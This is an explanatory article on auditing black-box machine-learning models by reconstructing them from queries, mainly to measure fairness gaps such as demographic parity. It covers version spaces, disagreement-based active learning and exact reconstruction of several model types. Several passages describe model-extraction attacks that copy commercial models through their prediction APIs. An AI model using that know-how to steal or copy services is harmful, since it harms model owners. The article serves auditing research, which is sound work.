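# Auditing by model reconstruction: what learning a black-box model from queries reveals, and what it costs

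## The audit problem and two ways to answer it

In auditing by model reconstruction, an auditor who cannot see how a machine-learning model works sends it inputs, records the answers, builds a copy that gives the same answers, and examines the copy. Alternatively, the auditor can skip the copy and estimate only the number the audit needs. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) sort existing fairness audits into these two groups.

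Suppose a lender uses a model to decide loan applications, and a regulator must report how far approval rates differ between men and women. The regulator can submit applications to the model and see which ones it approves, but the lender doesn't share the model's code or the data behind it. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) set up the problem in this form, and much of the later theory starts from it.

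How a real regulator would use the number depends on its jurisdiction. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has stopped using statistical evidence of unintended bias under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organisations sued over it in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' counsel. The European Union classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the trade association Leaseurope says the EU's rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027.

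### What the auditor sees and what it must report

The regulator in this case has black-box access. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, define this as the ability only to run the model on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs. They compare it to crash-testing a car without being allowed to open the bonnet. A query is one input together with the model's answer. In their basic form, both routes assume that the answers are honest and that the model is the one the lender actually uses.

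The auditor usually also assumes that the model belongs to a particular set of possible models, called the hypothesis class. A common choice is linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an applicant by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total passes a cutoff. Yan and Zhang assume the regulator knows the class and nothing else about the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) drops the assumption that the auditor knows the class the owner originally used.

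The class matters because it lets the auditor use one answer to infer others. If every model in the class counts a higher income in the applicant's favour, an approval at an income of 30,000 means that an otherwise identical applicant with 40,000 would also be approved. Without any such assumption, the auditor learns only about the applicant queried.

The number that the audit is meant to find is the audited property, written μ. In the lending case it is the demographic parity gap, also called statistical parity:

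μ(h) = Pr(h(x) = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(h(x) = 1 | A = 0)

Here h is the model, x is an applicant, h(x) = 1 is an approval, and A is the applicant's group. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) give a small example with six people in each group. The model approves four people in one group and two in the other, so the gap is 4/6 − 2/6, or one third. They take the absolute value of the gap, while Ajarra and Basu keep the sign because a reader of the audit will want to know which group has the lower approval rate. With more than two groups, Ajarra and Basu report the largest gap between any pair.

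The gap depends on both the model and the population. A model might refuse every woman over ninety and approve every man of that age, but this would barely change the gap if almost nobody over ninety applies. So the auditor needs to know who the applicants are as well as how the model treats them.

Some audits only have to determine whether the gap exceeds a legal limit. An estimate is also enough for this, unless it is too close to the limit. If the limit is 0.10, an estimate of 0.12 that could be off by 0.05 doesn't show whether the gap exceeds it. Other rules use a ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. When approvals are rare, a lender can break this rule even with a small demographic parity gap, although Yan and Zhang suggest that a small gap is the stronger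 requirement. If the lender approves 5% of one group and 2% of the other, the gap is only 0.03, but the ratio is 40%.

### The two routes, step by step

Ajarra and Basu write out both routes as protocols. The reconstructing auditor starts with a hypothesis class, a pool of applicant records and a fixed number of queries, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find an applicant about whom at least two models in the class disagree, and query the lender's model on that applicant.
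2. Strike out every model that gives a different answer from the one received. The models that remain form the version space.
3. Repeat with the remaining models until the queries run out.
4. Pick any surviving model as the surrogate, the approximate copy of the lender's model.
5. Compute the gap on the surrogate and report it as the lender's. This figure is the plug-in estimate.

The last step uses no queries, because the auditor owns the surrogate and can run it on as many records as it likes.

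Direct estimation needs no hypothesis class:

1. Draw people at random from each group.
2. Query the lender's model on each of them.
3. Work out the share of approvals in each group.
4. Subtract one share from the other and report the difference.

A toy version of the lending case shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a certain income, and the regulator knows this but does not know the cutoff. The regulator sorts the records of 100,000 applicants by income and queries the applicant in the middle. If that applicant is approved, everyone with a higher income would be too, so the cutoff is in the lower half. If the applicant is refused, it is in the upper half. Each query halves the remaining range, so 17 queries are enough to locate the cutoff in the list. The regulator then knows all 100,000 decisions and can compute the gap in that pool exactly.

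Suppose the regulator was wrong, and the model also uses applicants' debts. The 17 answers will still fit some income cutoff perfectly, because in this kind of search no answer can contradict the earlier ones. The surrogate will be wrong, and the regulator won't be able to tell from the record. Direct estimation would take far more than 17 queries here, but its result would hold whatever inputs the model used.

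### Error, failure probability and the size of the class

Two numbers describe how good an estimate has to be. The error ε is the largest acceptable distance between the reported gap and the true one. With ε = 0.02, a report of 0.12 means the true gap lies between 0.10 and 0.14. The failure probability δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the audit miss by more than ε. With δ = 0.05, at most about five in a hundred repeated audits would miss. The cutoff search above uses no randomness, so both numbers are zero for its pool of records, provided the assumption about the model is right.

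Query complexity is the number of queries a method needs to reach error at most ε with failure probability at most δ. Yan and Zhang derive it for direct estimation from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random answers can stray from its expected value. By this inequality, ln(2/δ)/ε² people from each group are enough to estimate the difference between two group averages. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,476 people per group, or 2,952 queries.

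Increasing precision adds the most queries. Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the number required to 11,806, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it only to 4,240. These numbers are based on worst-case guarantees. The usual normal approximation would require about half as many queries, but that number also grows with 1/ε².

For reconstruction, the number of queries needed also depends on how rich the hypothesis class is. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Income cutoffs have d = 1. A cutoff can approve or refuse any single applicant, but given two applicants with different incomes, no cutoff approves the poorer and refuses the richer. With two features, such as income and debt, a linear classifier separates applicants with a straight line. It can label three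 applicants in all eight possible ways if they do not all lie on one line, but it cannot label any four in every possible way, so d = 3. The richest class, all possible models over n distinct applicants, has d = n, and the auditor must query every applicant to reconstruct the model.

Direct estimation is indifferent to d. The 2,952 queries suffice for an income cutoff and for a neural network alike.

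### Which inputs, and what comes back

In the membership query model, the auditor may make up any input. For example, it could take an approved applicant and a refused one, then query invented applicants between them until it finds where the decision changes. In pool-based querying, the auditor can pick the most informative record from an existing pool, but cannot query anyone outside it.

An auditor can use invented applicants to learn a function, but they are nearly useless for measuring a rate, because the share of approvals among them is a poor guide to the share among real people. A direct estimate therefore needs records that represent the population. An auditor who reconstructs the model can learn it from invented applicants, but still needs representative records, with group membership attached, to compute the gap between groups. These records don't need to include the lender's decisions,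 so they are easier to get, though not always easy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of models for recidivism and healthcare coverage, and found that minimising or anonymising individual-level data can sharply raise the error in measures of group parity.

How much each query reveals also depends on the form of the answer. Some models return only a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", while others return a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that in logistic regression, a widely used kind of linear model, a simple transformation turns each score into one linear equation in the model's unknown weights. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, counting the constant term, so 21 randomly chosen queries will almost always determine it completely.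 Using labels alone, the researchers could still copy several kinds of model to over 99% agreement, but some required up to 100 times as many queries.

Scores add little to a direct estimate of the demographic parity gap, because the gap is calculated from approvals, which the labels already record.

### Why auditors run short of queries

Price is the obvious reason, but a weak one for small models. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries to models on its prediction service. At that rate, the 2,952 queries above would have cost about $1.50. An audit costs more when the model is a large language model, or when the auditor has to start again after every update. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues describe both problems in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), along with limits on how fast a service accepts queries. *CAFÉ* (2025), a study of how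 to test whether a model has forgotten deleted data, also treats rate limits and per-call charges as normal for an auditor.

Data protection problems are harder to solve with money. A query about a real applicant gives that person's details to whoever runs the model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that large audits can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires using no more personal data than necessary.

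Often the two sides agree on a number in advance. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-call budget and a ±0.02 target for an audit that compares how accurately a model ranks cases in two groups. For the demographic parity gap, 1,000 calls to random applicants, half from each group, guarantee an estimate only to within about ±0.086 at δ = 0.05. Reaching ±0.02 by the same method would take 18,446 calls.

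The model's owner has its own reason to want fewer queries. Cen and Alur note that enough queries will, in theory, rebuild any trained model, so they suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate. Such a cap would directly restrict auditors who work by reconstructing the model. Security researchers call this method model extraction and study it as an attack. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it on a decision tree for credit risk, which they had trained in their own account on the commercial service BigML. They needed 1,150 queries and under eleven minutes, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

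An extraction attacker may want a free substitute for a paid service, or a way to find inputs that get past a spam filter. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists the field's measures of success. They include fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree, and efficiency, the quality of the copy relative to the number of queries used. An auditor can use the same methods but needs only one number at the end, and a copy contains far more information than that.

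Yan and Zhang doubt that an auditor should have to learn the whole model, but they also point to cases where learning takes fewer queries than sampling. For some linear classifiers, the number of queries grows with d·log(1/ε) for learning, compared with 1/ε² for sampling. An auditor can also use the surrogate to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the audit began, such as which applicants account for the gap. However, the auditor risks choosing the wrong hypothesis class, and the owner has an interest in keeping the model secret.

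## The set of models that fit the answers so far

The version space is the set of models left in the hypothesis class after the auditor removes every model that contradicts an answer. Mitchell described the method in *Version Spaces* (1977) in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

Write H for the hypothesis class, h* for the audited model and S for the inputs queried so far. The version space is then

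V(S) = {h in H : h(x) = h*(x) for every x in S}

Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, gives the same definition with training examples in place of queries. Each new query adds a condition, so the version space can only shrink or stay the same. An applicant splits the surviving models into those that would approve and those that would refuse, and the lender's answer rules out one group. An even split rules out half the models whatever the answer, and no query can guarantee ruling out more. Singling out one model therefore takes at least log₂|H| queries in the worst case, where |H| is the number of models in the class.

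Mitchell criticizes a simpler method, which keeps only one rule that fits the data, because it provides no way to detect when learning is finished or when the data are inconsistent. An auditor who keeps track of every model that fits the answers can detect both. The search is over when only one model is left, and if none are left, something is wrong with the answers or with the class of models being considered.

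Suppose a lender scores applicants from 1 to 100 and approves every score of at least t. The auditor knows the rule but not t, which may be any whole number from 1 (approve everyone) to 101 (refuse everyone), so the class contains 101 models. The auditor queries an applicant with a score of 51, and the lender approves. With any threshold above 51, the lender would have refused, so the answer rules out 50 models and leaves thresholds 1 to 51. An approval at a score of 26 then rules out thresholds 27 to 51.

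### Where the surviving models disagree

After those two approvals, the auditor can predict some decisions without asking. All the surviving thresholds, 1 to 26, approve a score of 60. A query there would return an approval and strike out nothing. The survivors disagree only about scores from 1 to 25, and these scores are the disagreement region:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

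The models that fit the answers so far form the version space. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, used the term "region of uncertainty" for the set of inputs on which these models disagree. Let α be the share of the population inside this region. The audited model is in the version space, so a surrogate chosen from that space can differ from it only inside the region, and therefore errs on at most a share α of the population. The share α is also the probability that querying a randomly chosen applicant will rule out at least one model.

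Random sampling therefore wastes more queries as the audit goes on. Suppose scores are uniform on 1 to 100 in group 0 and on 51 to 100 in group 1. After the two approvals, only a quarter of group 0 and nobody in group 1 is still in dispute. An auditor who kept picking applicants at random, half from each group, would waste seven out of eight queries on average.

The auditor can test whether an applicant is in the region of disagreement without listing the surviving models. It tries to fit one model to all the answers so far plus an approval of that applicant, and another to the same answers plus a refusal. If both attempts succeed, the surviving models disagree about the applicant. This test is routine for linear classifiers but much harder for neural networks.

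### Querying only inside the region

Cohn and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called CAL after their initials. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes its principle as never asking for an answer that the learner can already deduce. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) presents the algorithm in rounds. This version follows the reconstruction protocol described earlier, but works in batches and has a stopping point. In each round, the auditor draws k applicants at random from the disagreement region, queries all of them, and only then eliminates the models that don't fit the answers and computes the new region. The rounds end once the region covers at most a share ε of the population.

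To draw a batch, the auditor can go through its pool of records and, without using any queries, skip those on which the remaining models all agree.

In the threshold example, CAL picks a disputed score at random, whereas binary search picks the middle one. The random choice adds few queries. If the auditor draws disputed scores one at a time, each equally likely, CAL finds t after 8.4 queries on average over the 101 thresholds, compared with 6.7 for binary search.

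For richer classes, the size of k depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ, which the learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, as *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) notes. It measures how widely the mistakes of nearly correct models are scattered. Let B(h*, r) be the set of models that differ from the audited model on at most a share r of the population. Then

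θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of Pr(x is in DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

A nearly correct threshold can be slightly too high or slightly too low, so the disputed scores cover at most a share r on each side of the true threshold, and θ is at most 2. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* gives this limit, a general limit of |H| for finite classes, and a limit of π√N for linear classifiers through the origin with N features and a uniform distribution. For 100 features, the last limit is about 31.

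The number of queries follows from two observations. First, a batch of k = 2θ·ln(|H|/δ′) applicants is large enough to remove, except with probability δ′, every model that is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the disagreement region. (One such model survives k random queries with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))ᵏ, which is no more than δ′/|H|.) Second, the models that survive the batch differ from the audited model on at most α/(2θ) of the population. By the definition of θ, their own disagreement region then covers at most θ · α/(2θ) = α/2. Each round at least halves the region, so about log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough, and the total is of order

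θ · log|H| · log(1/ε)

leaving out smaller terms. Yan and Zhang prove a bound of this order for audits, using a version of CAL without randomness. It considers twice as many applicants in each phase as in the one before, but queries only the disputed ones. Because the bound on the disputed share halves from phase to phase, the bound on queries per phase stays about the same.

For a class of 1,000 models with θ = 2 and an overall failure probability of 0.05, this argument guarantees a surrogate that errs on at most 1% of applicants after 336 queries, and on at most 0.1% after 490. If applicants are drawn at random from the whole population, the usual guarantees require 991 and 9,904 queries for the same error rates, because the number of queries grows with 1/ε. For infinite classes, such as linear classifiers with real-valued weights, log|H| is infinite, so Mohri's version of the bound uses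 the VC dimension d instead.

The bound can be loose. In the threshold example, once the auditor knows that the lender refuses a score of 20 and approves 21, every other answer is redundant. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* defines a version space compression set as a smallest set of answers that leaves the same version space, and here it has two answers. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, the size of this set sometimes gives a tighter bound on the number of queries CAL makes than θ does.

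A large θ can eliminate the saving. Hira and colleagues describe an extreme case, adapted here to lending. One model in the class approves all n applicants, and each of n other models refuses a different single applicant. If the lender approves everyone, then every applicant is in dispute and each approval rules out only one model. Here θ = n, and the auditor has to query all n applicants to identify the model.

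The population affects θ as much as the class does, and an auditor who can query only real records may have to work with an unfavourable population. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares learners who query sampled records with learners who may invent inputs, for linear classifiers through the origin. Learners limited to sampled records need only slightly more queries if the population meets two conditions: no plane through the origin contains a positive share of the records, and records occur near every direction or its opposite. If either condition fails, these learners may need as many as 1/ε queries where the others need log(1/ε), however many records they have. A yes/no column coded as 1 and 0 breaks the first condition, because every record with a 0 lies on one such plane, but this alone doesn't make the problem hard. Sharma also shows that,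 even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to search an enormous number of records to find the few worth querying.

### From surviving models to an interval for the gap

A regulator who wants only the demographic parity gap can compute it for every surviving model. The μ-diameter is the difference between the largest and the smallest result:

diam_μ(V) = max μ(h) − min μ(h), over all h in V

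The audited model is among the survivors, so its gap lies between these two extremes. If the auditor reports the midpoint, the error is at most half the μ-diameter. A plug-in estimate from an arbitrary survivor could be off by the full diameter.

In the threshold example, the lender approves a share (101 − t)/100 of group 0. It approves everyone in group 1 if t is at most 51, and a share (101 − t)/50 after that. Subtracting the first group's rate from the second's gives

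μ(t) = (t − 1)/100 for t up to 51, and (101 − t)/100 for t above 51

The gap rises from 0 at t = 1 to 0.50 at t = 51 and falls back to 0 at t = 101. Suppose the true threshold is 21, and the auditor always queries the middle of the remaining range, rounding down.

| Query | Score | Answer | Thresholds left | Scores in dispute | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1 to 101 | 1 to 100 | 0 to 0.50 |
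| 1 | 51 | approve | 1 to 51 | 1 to 50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 26 | approve | 1 to 26 | 1 to 25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 13 | refuse | 14 to 26 | 14 to 25 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 20 | refuse | 21 to 26 | 21 to 25 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 23 | approve | 21 to 23 | 21 and 22 | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| 6 | 22 | approve | 21 and 22 | 21 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 21 | approve | 21 | none | 0.20 |

The first answer rules out the half of the models with high thresholds, but it does not yet narrow the interval for the gap μ, because the remaining models, with low thresholds, produce the same range of gaps.

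Identifying t takes seven queries, because six answers can distinguish at most 64 of the 101 models. To report the gap within 0.05, the auditor needs a μ-diameter of at most 0.10, which four queries always achieve. At most seven neighbouring thresholds then remain, and their gaps differ by at most 0.06. Three queries aren't always enough, because they can divide the thresholds into only eight ranges, and it takes at least nine to keep the gaps within each range no more than 0.10 apart.

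Knowing the gap also isn't enough to identify the lender's model. At a threshold of 21, the lender approves 80% of group 0 and all of group 1. At 81, it approves 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The gap is 0.20 in both cases, yet the two models give opposite decisions to 60% of the applicants in each group. A regulator who reports only the gap wouldn't need to know which model the lender uses, but one who had to explain individual refusals would.

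The difference is even larger in the case from Hira and colleagues. With 100 applicants, 50 in each group, refusing one person moves the gap by 0.02. The interval is therefore −0.02 to 0.02 before the first query, but the auditor would need 100 queries to confirm that the lender approves everyone. An auditor who stops once the interval is narrow enough avoids making all 100.

### What the class contributes, and what happens if it is wrong

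These guarantees assume that the audited model belongs to the class and always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) call the second condition self-consistency. In their set-up, the owner tells the auditor its hypothesis class before the audit starts.

How quickly queries narrow the range of possible gaps depends mostly on the class of models the auditor assumes. Suppose the auditor of the 100-score lender allowed every possible way of approving and refusing the scores. There would be 2¹⁰⁰ models, and the gap could be anything from −0.50 to 0.50. The seven answers in the table would narrow this only to between −0.47 and 0.46. Each answer settles only one score, so the interval shrinks by 0.01 per query. Getting its width down to 0.10 would take 90 queries, compared with four if the auditor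 assumes a threshold. Godinot and colleagues regard this as a practical concern, because current models can fit very large training sets almost perfectly.

A narrower class gives a narrower interval, but the interval may be wrong. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 21 but also refuses every score above 90 as a likely sign of fraud. All seven answers in the table stay the same, so the auditor is still left with one threshold, a μ-diameter of zero and a reported gap of 0.20. But the lender actually approves 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, a gap of 0.10.

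One query at a score of 95 would have exposed the problem. The lender refuses that score, and no threshold approves 51 and refuses 95, so the version space would have been empty. CAL never makes this query because 95 was outside the disagreement region from the first answer onward. Queries outside the region are useless only if the class is right, and otherwise they may reveal that it is wrong.

It is therefore worth using some queries on randomly chosen applicants, including those whose decisions look certain. If the two groups are equally large, the fraud rule affects 15% of applicants, so 19 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected applicant.

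An empty version space means that at least one assumption has failed, but it doesn't identify which. The class may not contain the audited model, or the model may answer inconsistently. If it approves an application on Monday and refuses the same application on Tuesday, no deterministic model in any class fits both answers. The usual guarantee for CAL doesn't apply in either case, so *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) analyzes the algorithm separately for sets of models that might not include the best one.

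One remedy is A², a noise-tolerant version of CAL described by Hira and colleagues. It removes a model only when the model's error rate on the sampled inputs is worse than the best candidate's by more than chance would explain, rather than after a single wrong answer. If the best model in the class errs on a share ν of inputs, A² returns a surrogate that errs on at most ν + ε. The number of queries now contains the factor ν²/ε² + 1, which for ε = 0.01 is 2 when the best model errs on 1% of inputs and 101 when it errs on 10%. More queries can't reduce ν. In the fraud example, even the best threshold gets 15% of decisions wrong.

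Neural networks are harder to handle because nobody can list or neatly describe all the networks that fit a set of answers. Cohn and colleagues first tried querying wherever a single trained network's output was uncertain. Their target was two separate triangles, and in one run the initial random sample missed one of them. Ten more rounds of queries never found it, because the network classified that area wrongly with high confidence. The researchers then trained two networks that both fitted the answers, one accepting as few inputs as possible and the other as many as possible, and queried where the two disagreed. On a task with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially with the number of examples, while with random examples it fell roughly in inverse proportion. On a power-grid task with only one round of selected queries, the error was slightly lower, at 5.17% compared with 5.47%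 for the same number of random examples. They warned that for a complex network, the disagreement region can cover almost all possible inputs until the learner has nearly finished.

Hartmann and colleagues also train two extreme models, but push them towards the largest and smallest values of the audited property. The language models they audit return scores, and a small surrogate can't match every score exactly, so they loosen the definition of the version space with a tolerance λ:

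V_λ(S) = {h in H : |h(x) − h*(x)| ≤ λ for every x in S}

With a tolerance of λ = 0.05, if the black-box model answers 0.70, every surrogate that returns a value between 0.65 and 0.75 for the same query stays in the set. If λ is too small, there may be no surrogate that fits all the answers. If it is too large, the interval for the property becomes too wide to be useful.

Allowing a tolerance doesn't make up for a surrogate class that matches the audited system badly. Hartmann and colleagues used surrogates based on BERT, a small language model, to measure how differently a system ranks cases in two groups. When the audited system was a hate-speech classifier built on a close relative of BERT, the interval contained the true difference in 95.4% or 99.9% of rounds, depending on how they chose the queries. When it was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 33.3% and 37.0%. Some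 of the shortfall may arise because training can stop before it reaches the true extremes. Hartmann and colleagues treat the interval as a working proxy when the two architectures differ, and stress that the misses were small, about 0.01 on average. But the true differences in the GPT-4.1-mini audit were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so a typical miss was between a fifth and a half of the difference being measured.

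## Exact reconstruction and its query cost for each kind of model

If the audited model belongs to the auditor's hypothesis class, the auditor can sometimes calculate the model's parameters from its answers instead of narrowing down a set of candidates. This produces a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every input. The number of queries needed ranges from one to billions, depending on the kind of model and what it returns.

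### Logistic regression with scores

A logistic regression adds a constant β to the weighted sum of an applicant's d features and converts the total z into a score p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The auditor can compute z = ln(p/(1 − p)) from each score, which gives one linear equation in the weights and β. The auditor needs d + 1 independent equations to solve for them.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income (x₁) and debts (x₂), both in units of 10,000, and approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The auditor queries three applicants:

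| Income | Debts | Score p | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 2w₁ + β = 0 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | 4w₁ + β = 1 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.269 | −1 | 4w₁ + 2w₂ + β = −1 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.5, and so β = −1. The third then gives w₂ = −1. The lender approves anyone whose income is at least 20,000 plus twice their debts.

The three applicants have to differ in ways that let us solve for every weight. If none of them had debts, for example, we couldn't learn w₂ from the answers. Rounding also makes the reconstruction less precise, mostly when scores are close to 0 or 1. A score rounded to 0.73 still gives z to within about 0.03, but a score rounded to 0.99 is compatible with any z between 4.2 and 5.3.

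Tramèr and colleagues tested this method on logistic regressions trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tried. Because no query depends on earlier answers, an auditor can send them all in one batch.

With more than two outcomes, the equations are not linear, but numerical optimisation still finds the solution. For a model with five outcomes and 530 unknown parameters, 530 queries produced a reconstruction that agreed completely with the original. This approach is less reliable for neural networks, because the optimisation can end at parameters that fit the answers only approximately. On a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.7% agreement on test data with 2,225 queries and 99.96% with 11,125.

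Decision trees need another method because their scores don't vary smoothly with the input. A tree sorts applicants into groups, called leaves, through a series of tests such as "is income above 30,000?". Everyone in a leaf gets the same score, so the score works as a label for the leaf. The auditor starts with one applicant, changes one feature at a time, and notes where the score changes. These changes reveal the tests that lead to that leaf, as well as new leaves to explore. Reconstructing a tree trained on a survey about steak preferences took 4,013 queries. The search is harder when two leaves share a score, since the auditor can't immediately tell them apart.

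### Linear classifiers with labels only

When the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", the auditor has no totals to put into equations but can search for the points where the decision changes.

Among applicants without debts, the same lender refuses an income of 0 and approves 100,000. The auditor queries 50,000 (approved), then 25,000 (approved), then 12,500 (refused), and keeps halving the interval. After ten queries it has located the cutoff, 20,000, to within 100. The same search among applicants with debts of 10,000 finds a cutoff of 40,000. Two points determine a straight line, so the auditor now has the whole rule: income must be at least 20,000 plus twice the debts. The two searches took 24 queries, including the four starting points, compared with three when the lender returned scores.

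With d features, the boundary is a flat surface determined by d suitably placed points. Locating each point to within a fraction ε of the starting interval takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, so the total is of order d·log(1/ε). *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the same order for actively learning a linear classifier to error ε. For 20 features and a precision of one part in a thousand, boundary search takes about 200 queries, whereas 21 would be enough if the model returned scores.

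Labels reveal the decisions but not the scores behind them. If the lender multiplied both weights and the constant by ten, every score except 0.5 would change, but every decision would stay the same. The auditor can still measure the demographic parity gap from the decisions alone. A bigger practical limitation is that the auditor must be able to invent applicants halfway between two others, which works for income but not for a yes/no feature such as home ownership.

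### When the model also returns explanations

Yadav and colleagues asked how many queries an auditor saves if the model's owner explains each decision. They audited feature sensitivity, which is the share of pairs of applicants, identical except for one feature such as gender, that the model treats differently. The auditor must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if this share exceeds ε, and must always answer "no" if it is zero.

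Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs until one is responsive. This takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) pairs for any model. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 queries.

A counterfactual explanation reduces this to a single query for linear classifiers. It gives the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 20,000, and the closest approved applicant has an income of 44,000 and debts of 12,000. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the changes, +4,000 and −8,000, are in the same proportion as the weights, 0.5 and −1. A feature with a weight of zero wouldn't change, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature of interest changed.

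The same answer reveals the rest of the decision rule, because the closest approved applicant lies on the boundary, which determines the cutoff. But the counterfactual must be the closest point among all possible inputs, including ones with fractional values for gender. If the lender offers only counterfactuals from its training data, or only ones that applicants could act on, the changes need not be proportional to the weights.

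Other explanations, such as anchors, guarantee less. An anchor is a box around the queried applicant within which almost everyone gets the same decision. The auditor can use invented applicants inside the box as extra labelled examples without querying them. In the worst case, the box contains only applicants whose decisions the auditor could already infer, so the bound for Yadav and colleagues' anchor-based auditor is of order d·log(2c/ε), where c is a constant. This is no better than learning the classifier without explanations. With more typical anchors, the auditor reached a lower error with less than half as many queries on a dataset about adults' incomes.

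For decision trees, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the feature of interest on that path and, if it isn't there, changes one of the other features to reach a different branch. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, which takes a number of queries proportional to the number of nodes, but it usually finishes much sooner. On a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit-default data, it needed 54 queries on average, while random testing needed 905. On a tree with 4,196 nodes trained on forest-cover data, the averages were two and nine, a difference of only about seven queries.

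All these reductions in queries depend on honest explanations. An auditor can check an anchor by sampling inputs inside it, but detecting an error of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing random pairs instead if the owner is likely to lie.

They also prove that any method that learns a model exactly in T queries can be used to audit it in T queries, provided the auditor can compute the audited property from the model. An audit therefore needs at most as many queries as exact reconstruction, and may need fewer.

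### Systems that remember earlier inputs

A model may respond to a whole history rather than to one record. Suppose a bank's monitoring system reads a customer's monthly payments and permanently flags the account after two missed payments in a row. The system is a finite-state machine with three states: no recent missed payment, one missed payment, and flagged.

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the standard algorithm for learning such machines. L* uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the auditor submits a history and learns whether the machine would flag it. In an equivalence query, the auditor proposes a complete machine and either learns that it is correct or receives a counterexample, which is a history the proposed machine gets wrong.

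L* identifies states by their future behaviour. If two histories lead to the same answers however they continue, they have led to the same state. In the bank's case, the algorithm proceeds like this:

1. The auditor queries the empty history, one payment made (P) and one payment missed (M). The system flags none of them, so the auditor proposes a machine that never flags anyone.
2. The counterexample is two missed payments, MM. The auditor adds this history and the ones that extend it by one month.
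3. The empty history and M have both gone unflagged, but one more missed payment leads to a flag only after M. They must therefore be different states, and the auditor adds "one more missed payment" as a test for every history.

The answers now look like this:

| History | Flagged now? | Flagged after one more missed payment? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| P | no | no |
| M | no | yes |
| MP | no | no |
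| MM | yes | yes |
| MMP | yes | yes |
| MMM | yes | yes |

The answers form three different patterns, so the auditor proposes a machine with three states, and the second equivalence query confirms it. Filling in the table required membership queries on 11 different histories. For a machine with n states and k possible inputs per step, L* needs at most n equivalence queries and on the order of k·m·n² membership queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. Once the auditor has an exact copy, they can use model checking to test a rule against every possible history.

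A deployed system can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries, because nobody compares the auditor's proposed machine with the real one. Angluin instead tests the proposal on random histories. A proposal that is wrong on more than 1% of histories has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 such tests, so one that passes is only probably and approximately correct. An auditor who relied on membership queries alone could miss a state that only one long sequence reaches. If a machine reacts only to one sequence of ten payments made or missed, the auditor may have to try all 1,024 sequences to find it.

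### ReLU networks with numerical outputs

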